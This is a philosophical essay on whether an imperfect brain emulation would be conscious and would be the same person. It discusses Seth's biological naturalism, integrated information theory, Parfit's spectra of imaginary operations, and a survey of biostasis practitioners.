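Searle's comparison with a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, has a similar weakness. A simulated calculator does add numbers, because adding is getting from the right inputs to the right outputs in a suitable way. A good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious if consciousness is like adding, but no simulation would be if it is like getting wet. Seth thinks consciousness may be like digestion and blood circulation, which need particular materials. These comparisons don't show which kind of thing consciousness is.

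Seth argues that life matters because a neuron is a living cell that constantly rebuilds itself, and a brain regulates the body that keeps it alive. He finds it short-sighted to treat these processes as mere support for the right computation. As Campero and colleagues summarise his view, the need to stay alive affects every level of an organism, so mind and material cannot be cleanly separated the way software and hardware can.

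Seth defines biological naturalism as the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't think life has to be carbon-based, and he expects artificial consciousness to become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He could therefore accept a conscious artefact that maintained and rebuilt itself. But self-maintenance is something a system does, so a broad enough definition of function includes it. On that definition, a program on an ordinary computer has a large functional error, because the computer doesn't rebuild itself. Much of Seth's case is compatible with a functionalism that counts metabolism as a function. It supports the living-matter claim only if function is defined more narrowly, for example as information processing.

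In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025), Block distinguishes a role from the mechanism that fills it. For example, fragility is the role of breaking when hit, and the weak bonds in a piece of glass are a mechanism that fills it. Block thinks functionalists have been too quick to assume that consciousness is a role and not the biological mechanism that fills it in animals. He argues that people who judge by roles will find computers more plausible candidates for consciousness, while people who judge by mechanisms will favour simple animals. A perfect brain emulation has all the brain's computational roles and none of its biological mechanisms, so the two groups disagree about it completely.

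Someone could also think that an error rate of zero is not enough without thinking that consciousness requires life. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three tiny networks. Each has three units that can be on or off, turns on its output after counting eight inputs, and goes through the same sequence of overall states. But the units affect one another differently in each network, and according to the theory, two of the networks each form a unified whole while the third splits into separate parts. The theory implies that even a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would have little or no consciousness, because the computer's physical parts aren't connected the way a brain's are. It also implies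 that an artificial brain with the right physical connections could be conscious without being alive.

### What functionalists say in reply

One functionalist reply is that a brain's biochemistry changes from hour to hour. Brain temperature rises and falls over the day, hormone levels change, and adenosine builds up while a person is awake. People remain conscious through these changes, so consciousness can't depend on one exact biochemical state.

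The reply works against anyone who thinks that every molecular detail matters. But the chemical changes that accompany dreamless sleep do temporarily end experience, or nearly end it. A functionalist can explain this too, because the sleeping brain also works differently from the waking one. None of these changes stops metabolism, so they show that experience can survive changes in living chemistry, but not that it could survive without living chemistry.

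Cases in which metabolism does stop are no more helpful. When someone's heart stops, she loses consciousness within about ten seconds. A biological naturalist may say this is because her brain cells no longer have the energy to do what living cells do, and a functionalist may say it is because her neurons have stopped signalling normally. Both happen at nearly the same time, and nobody has ever seen a brain in nature keep its full function without living cells.

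Functionalists can also ask which biological details matter, and why. Searle never identified the causal powers he had in mind. Seth's answer about self-maintenance is more specific, but it is still unclear why rebuilding a cell membrane should make anything feel like something. Metabolism may just be how evolution happened to power brains, as a spring is one way to power a clock.

This is a fair demand, but functionalists face it too. They have to say which functions matter, at what level of detail, and why performing them should feel like anything. It would be no stranger for consciousness to depend on biology in some unexplained way than for it to depend on organisation. Parra thinks the burden of proof falls on people who want to ignore the brain's complexity. That is reasonable for anyone who claims that a particular emulation is conscious, but Parra has the same burden when he claims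 that it isn't.

### How to tell the claims apart

Scientists can test the omission claim one process at a time by blocking it in living tissue, removing it from the emulation, and checking whether both change in the same way. Randi's mutant worms allow this test for signals from dense-core vesicles. The emulation should behave like a normal worm with these signals and like a mutant without them.

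It may also be possible to measure how much detail an emulation needs. Let Y(t) be all the spikes and voltages in a brain at time t, and M(t) the state of its molecules. The molecules add nothing to a prediction of the next spikes and voltages if

P(Y(t+1) | Y(t), M(t)) = P(Y(t+1) | Y(t))

Seth describes recent methods for measuring how close this kind of condition comes to holding. It holds by design in a working computer, so a programmer can ignore the electrons. In a brain it may hold only partly or not at all. If it fails, the modeller has to add some of the molecules to Y and test again.

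Repeating this would provide evidence about the no-substitute claim. Suppose a modeller adds dendrites, then neuropeptides, then glia, and the error falls from 20 per cent to 12, 8 and 7. If the brain's own variability accounts for 6 of those 7 points, only 1 point is left to explain. If it accounts for just 1 and the error stops falling whatever she adds, she may have found a limit on what her kind of machine can do. She might also have missed a process, so one failure would not prove that a better substitute is impossible.

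Neither test would help with the living-matter claim. Suppose engineers build a perfect emulation of a woman's brain and ask whether it is in pain. It will give the same answer that she would have given, because the same functional organisation produces the answer. This is true whether function is enough for experience or living matter is necessary. The two hypotheses make the answer equally likely, so

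P(answer | function is enough) / P(answer | living matter is necessary) = 1

An observer who gave the two hypotheses equal odds before hearing the answer should still give them equal odds afterwards. Neither a year of conversation nor a recording of every simulated spike would change this. An imperfect emulation is no more informative, because both hypotheses predict the same effects from its errors.

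Derek Shiller, a philosopher who also commented on Parra's post, asked how quantum effects could influence our beliefs about consciousness in the specific way needed to explain them. If they don't, those beliefs would be insensitive to the truth. The living-matter claim has a similar problem. If it is right, the emulated woman would sincerely believe that she was conscious and would be wrong, and the original holds the same belief because of the same functional organisation. A biological naturalist can answer that the original's belief is true and has the right cause, because it comes from neurons that produce experience. But the naturalist has to admit that the original would have believed it whether or not she was conscious.

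Because no decisive test is available, Campero and colleagues recommend deciding how much confidence each objection deserves. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that experience requires living matter should give even a perfect emulation on a computer at most a 70 per cent chance of being conscious. Reducing the error rate can bring an imperfect emulation's chance closer to 70 per cent, but not above it.

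## Whether an imperfect emulation is the same person

Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that even a conscious emulation of someone's brain need not be that person, because nobody really understands what personal identity depends on.

"The same" can mean exactly alike, or it can mean one and the same thing. Two new copies of a novel are the same only in the first sense, and an error rate measures only how closely an emulation matches the original. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* presents a thought experiment in which surgeons transfer the mind of a dying patient, C, to a machine before his body dies. If C is a human organism, he dies with his body, and a more accurate machine would not have saved him. Accuracy can help him survive only if he is something like a mind.

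Consciousness and identity may tolerate different errors. Suppose engineers copy all the wiring of a woman's brain but give every synapse the average strength for its type. If the pattern of strengths stores long-term memories, as some neuroscientists think, the emulation will have none of hers, though it might still feel pain. An error that acted like the anesthetic propofol might preserve her memories but prevent experience.

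### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom list the following levels of success for a brain emulation project.

| Level | Achievement |
|---|---|
| 1a | An inventory of the brain's parts at some scale, and of how they interact |
| 1b | A complete high-resolution scan of a brain |
| 2 | A database that combines the two |
| 3 | A model with activity typical of a brain, such as deep sleep |
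| 4 | A model with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | An emulation of one individual's brain |
| 6a | An emulation that can fill a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b | An emulation with the kind of experience the original brain would have had |
| 6c | An emulation that continues the original person |

A level 4 emulation could have a human mind without being any particular person. At level 5, the emulation's activity must be more like the original brain's than like any other brain's, and it should retain most of the original person's memories and skills.

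The first of these conditions is weaker than it sounds, because an inaccurate emulation can still be more like the woman's brain than like anyone else's. Suppose that, on some measure of distance, the brain most similar to hers differs from it by 10 units. Any emulation less than 5 units from her brain must then be more than 5 units from every other brain, so it meets the condition. The amount of error allowed therefore depends on how much people's brains differ.

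Level 6c requires the emulation to be the same person as the original, or a "surviving continuer" of that person. Sandberg and Bostrom add that it should be rational for the original person to care about the emulation's future as she cares about her own. They do not examine levels 6a to 6c further, and they say it isn't obvious whether an emulation that reached level 5 would also reach these levels. They think a copy of the brain made of the same kinds of matter would pass every other test, but even that copy might fail 6c. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the preservation of personality out of their report.

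### Parfit's spectra

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) approached the problem through several series of imaginary operations. In one, the physical spectrum, scientists replace a varying percentage of the cells in his brain and body with exact duplicates. If they replace 1 per cent, the person who wakes up is surely Parfit. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica from new matter.

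Everyone in this series has the same memories and character and believes that he is Parfit, so carrying out the operations would not reveal where Parfit stopped existing, if he did. Parfit thought most people would find it least implausible to say that he survives in every case, even the last. Someone who says this accepts, as a defender of emulation must, that a person can survive without his original brain.

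In the combined spectrum, the new cells differ from the ones they replace. After the first small operation, the person has lost a few of Parfit's memories, gained a few of the film star Greta Garbo's, and started to enjoy acting. Further along the spectrum, the person has more of her features and fewer of Parfit's. At the far end, scientists destroy Parfit and make a replica of Garbo as she was at thirty.

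Parfit can't survive in all of these cases, because the last person has no connection with him. Either there is a sharp borderline somewhere, or in some cases the question "Is this Parfit?" has no answer. Parfit chose the second. He thought that someone who knew exactly which cells the scientists had replaced, and which memories and traits remained, would know everything about what had happened. Calling the result Parfit and calling it someone else would be two ways of describing the same outcome. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, compares this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. Few people think there is a hidden fact about whether it is the same club.

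An imperfect emulation is like a case in Parfit's combined spectrum, since both the material and the psychology have changed. His argument depends only on the gradual loss of connections with the original, so it applies even though the emulation's errors would probably not make it resemble Garbo or anyone else.

Derek Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still holding a belief. There can be many or few of these links, so an emulation could preserve much of what matters even if there were no answer to whether it was the same person.

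Parfit thought the value of the outcome depends on what has changed as well as how much, so keeping nine-tenths of the usual psychological connections need not be nine-tenths as good as ordinary survival. He imagined hypnosis that removed his laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, along with all memories of a wretched life, and thought the loss of connection might be well worth it. By the same reasoning, a woman might prefer an emulation with a 5 per cent error that removed a phobia to one with a 1 per cent error that removed her love for her children.

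### The case for all or nothing

The best reason to think that identity is all or nothing is that if someone will hurt the emulation tomorrow, it seems that the woman either will feel the pain or won't. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Richard Swinburne argued that a future pain can't be partly one's own, and Parfit agreed that the idea makes no sense.

In a story that Parfit adapted from Williams, a surgeon tells a man that he will operate on the man's brain while the man is conscious and in agony. As he operates, the surgeon will erase the man's memories, give him false memories of being Napoleon, and then give him Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems to give the man a reason to expect that the pain will stop being his. Williams thought the example suggested that a person survives as long as his brain does, whatever happens to his psychology. If he was right, even an emulation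 with no errors would not be the original person.

Other philosophers think identity is a further fact, separate from both the brain and its psychology. Roderick Chisholm insisted that there is a definite answer to whether a future person will be me, even when all the usual criteria fail. Parfit replied that a sharp borderline in the combined spectrum would be very hard to believe, because a few cells would make the difference between life and death and nobody could ever find out which cells.

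A believer in a further fact has a good answer to this. They can say that the difference between life and death consists in the further fact, and that the few cells only mark the point at which it changes, as one more gram can tip a balance. If that fact is neither physical nor psychological, it is unsurprising that observation can't locate it.

This position is consistent but hard to accept. If nothing observable depends on the further fact, someone could stop existing during the night, and a new person with the same memories could wake in her bed. A woman who refused emulation for this reason would have the same reason to fear falling asleep. Parfit accepted that there could have been evidence for a separate self. For instance, brain damage might always have either left people essentially unchanged or given them a completely new personality, but in fact it can also change them partially.

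Kent thinks science might still discover further facts about identity. Before people knew about genes, someone could reasonably have said that being a child's father was nothing more than acting as the father and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA added another fact that many consider important. A theory of consciousness might do the same for identity, and might even imply that an emulation on an ordinary computer is never the original person.

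Parfit seems to have the better argument on present evidence, but it gives little comfort to someone who wants to know whether she will feel the pain. Parfit admitted that he started believing in a further fact again whenever he forgot the arguments against it.

Some of her concerns don't depend on which theory of identity is right. Parfit distinguished the direct fear of pain and death from the concern people have about their own future because of other things they care about, such as protecting their families or finishing a book. An emulation that could bring up her children would meet her concern for them whether or not it was her. How accurate it had to be would then depend on what the children needed.

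### A year's change as a yardstick

Most people expect to survive the next year, although they will forget things and change in other ways. This suggests a yardstick: an emulation is close enough if it differs from you today no more than you will differ in a year. If D is a measure of difference, E the emulation, P₀ the person today and P₁ the same person a year later, the condition is

D(E, P₀) ≤ D(P₀, P₁)

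Parfit provides some support for choosing a period this short. He thought his connections with himself tomorrow might not be much closer than those with himself next year, but were far closer than those with himself in forty years.

Applying the yardstick is harder, because people change in several ways at once. Consider a violinist named Clara. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Change in Clara after a year | Emulation's difference from Clara today | Ratio |
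|---|---|---|---|
| Memories lost, out of 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Changed answers to 200 questions about character | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Skills lost, out of 100 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

The emulation passes the memory test, fails the character test and barely passes the skills test. Even the skills result could be misleading, because the four skills it lost might all be needed to play the violin, whereas Clara would ordinarily lose four she never used.

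Combining the ratios doesn't settle the matter. Suppose memory gets a weight of w and the other two tests share the rest equally. The weighted average is

0.5w + 1.75(1 − w) = 1.75 − 1.25w

This is no more than 1 if w is at least 0.6. Someone who agrees with the philosopher John Locke that memory makes a person the same over time would therefore accept the emulation. Parfit said he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a very different and obnoxious character, so he might give memory less weight and reject the emulation. But Clara might welcome the failure if the 50 changed answers showed that the emulation was kinder and less anxious than she was.

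The causes of the changes may matter too. Clara might become less patient over a year because she is older or has been caring for a sick parent, while her emulation might change in the same way because a receptor was modelled badly. On one version of the psychological theory of identity, character continues through radical change if the change has a normal cause, but not if it comes from tampering with the brain. Parfit preferred versions that allow abnormal causes, but some people will disagree.

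A more serious problem is that Clara still has the same living brain after a year. If that is why she survives, the size of the change doesn't explain her survival, and limiting an emulation's errors to the same size won't make it Clara. The argument from neurons lost in ageing has a similar limit. The comparison with ordinary change can show that a person can survive a certain amount of psychological change, but the defender needs a separate argument that she can survive the loss of her brain.

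### How a chain of good copies can end with a stranger

Suppose engineers make a second emulation by copying the first. Let one unit be the amount Clara changes in a year. The first emulation differs from Clara by 0.8 units, and the second differs from the first by the same amount, so each passes when the engineers compare it with its predecessor. But the second may differ from Clara by as much as 1.6 units and fail when they compare it with her.

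Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Being within one unit of someone is not transitive, so being the same person can't consist in that. Unlike the sorites paradox, this problem doesn't depend on a vague word, because the one-unit limit is exact.

How quickly the copies drift depends on the kind of error. If each of 50 copies differs from the one before by one unit in an independent, random direction, the final copy will typically be about √50, or 7, units from Clara. If the errors are systematic, it could be 50 units away. Lost memories add up even when the losses are random, because a copy can't recover what its predecessor lost. If each copy loses 6 per cent of the memories that remain, the fiftieth will have 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 per cent, of Clara's.

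Parfit describes a similar chain of people who reproduce by dividing in two, like amoebae. The first is Eve, and the fiftieth is Quinquagesima. Each remembers most of her predecessor's life, but memories fade and ambitions change. Quinquagesima can still speak and swim as Eve could, but she need not share any memory or trait that distinguished Eve from the others.

They are still linked by an unbroken chain of overlapping connections, which Parfit calls psychological continuity. Unlike connectedness, continuity is transitive in one direction of time. A defender could say that continuity is enough for survival, and that Clara at ninety will also have little in common with Clara at five. But few people would be satisfied with continuity alone. Parfit imagines learning that in two days he will remember nothing except what happens tomorrow. The chain of memories would be unbroken, but he would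 have lost all memory of his past life. Clara's changes between five and ninety also take a lifetime, whereas a laboratory might make 50 copies in an afternoon.

Engineers could prevent this kind of drift by making every copy from the original scan and comparing it with that scan. But they would have to distinguish copying errors from changes caused by experience. An emulation that has been running for ten years should have changed, and restoring it to match the scan would erase ten years of its life.

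### What practitioners think

In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked people involved in biostasis whether they would regard an emulation of themselves as survival. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving the person later. Of the 46 people invited between April and June 2025, 22 replied.

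One question was about emulation as "a revival option for yourself", and the answers were about whether it "would be revival and allow for continuity of experience". Respondents were to imagine a full emulation, done optimally, with brain-like hardware if necessary. Those who would never want biostasis could answer the way they thought someone they knew would.

| Answer | Number | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
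| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59 |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14 |
| Unsure | 1 | 5 |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5 |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18 |

There were so few respondents that each accounts for almost 5 percentage points. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who choose to work in biostasis are likely to be unusually optimistic about it. They cite a survey of cryonicists in which about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite David Bourget and David Chalmers's survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact replica elsewhere. About 40 per cent of the philosophers considered this death, and 35 per cent survival.

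The practitioners' answers don't show how much error they would accept, because the question described an optimal emulation. In a different question, McKenzie and colleagues asked which measurements of a preserved brain would make respondents more than 95 per cent confident that it still held the information critical for identity and *most* long-term memories. Seventeen of 21 chose detailed images of the connections between neurons, while four said no measurement would convince them. A preserved brain could apparently lose some memories and still meet this standard, but the researchers did not ask how many.

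One respondent said that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while one of someone with philosophical doubts might be distressed to learn it was an emulation. So if an emulation of Clara insisted it was Clara, it might only be repeating what she believed before the scan.
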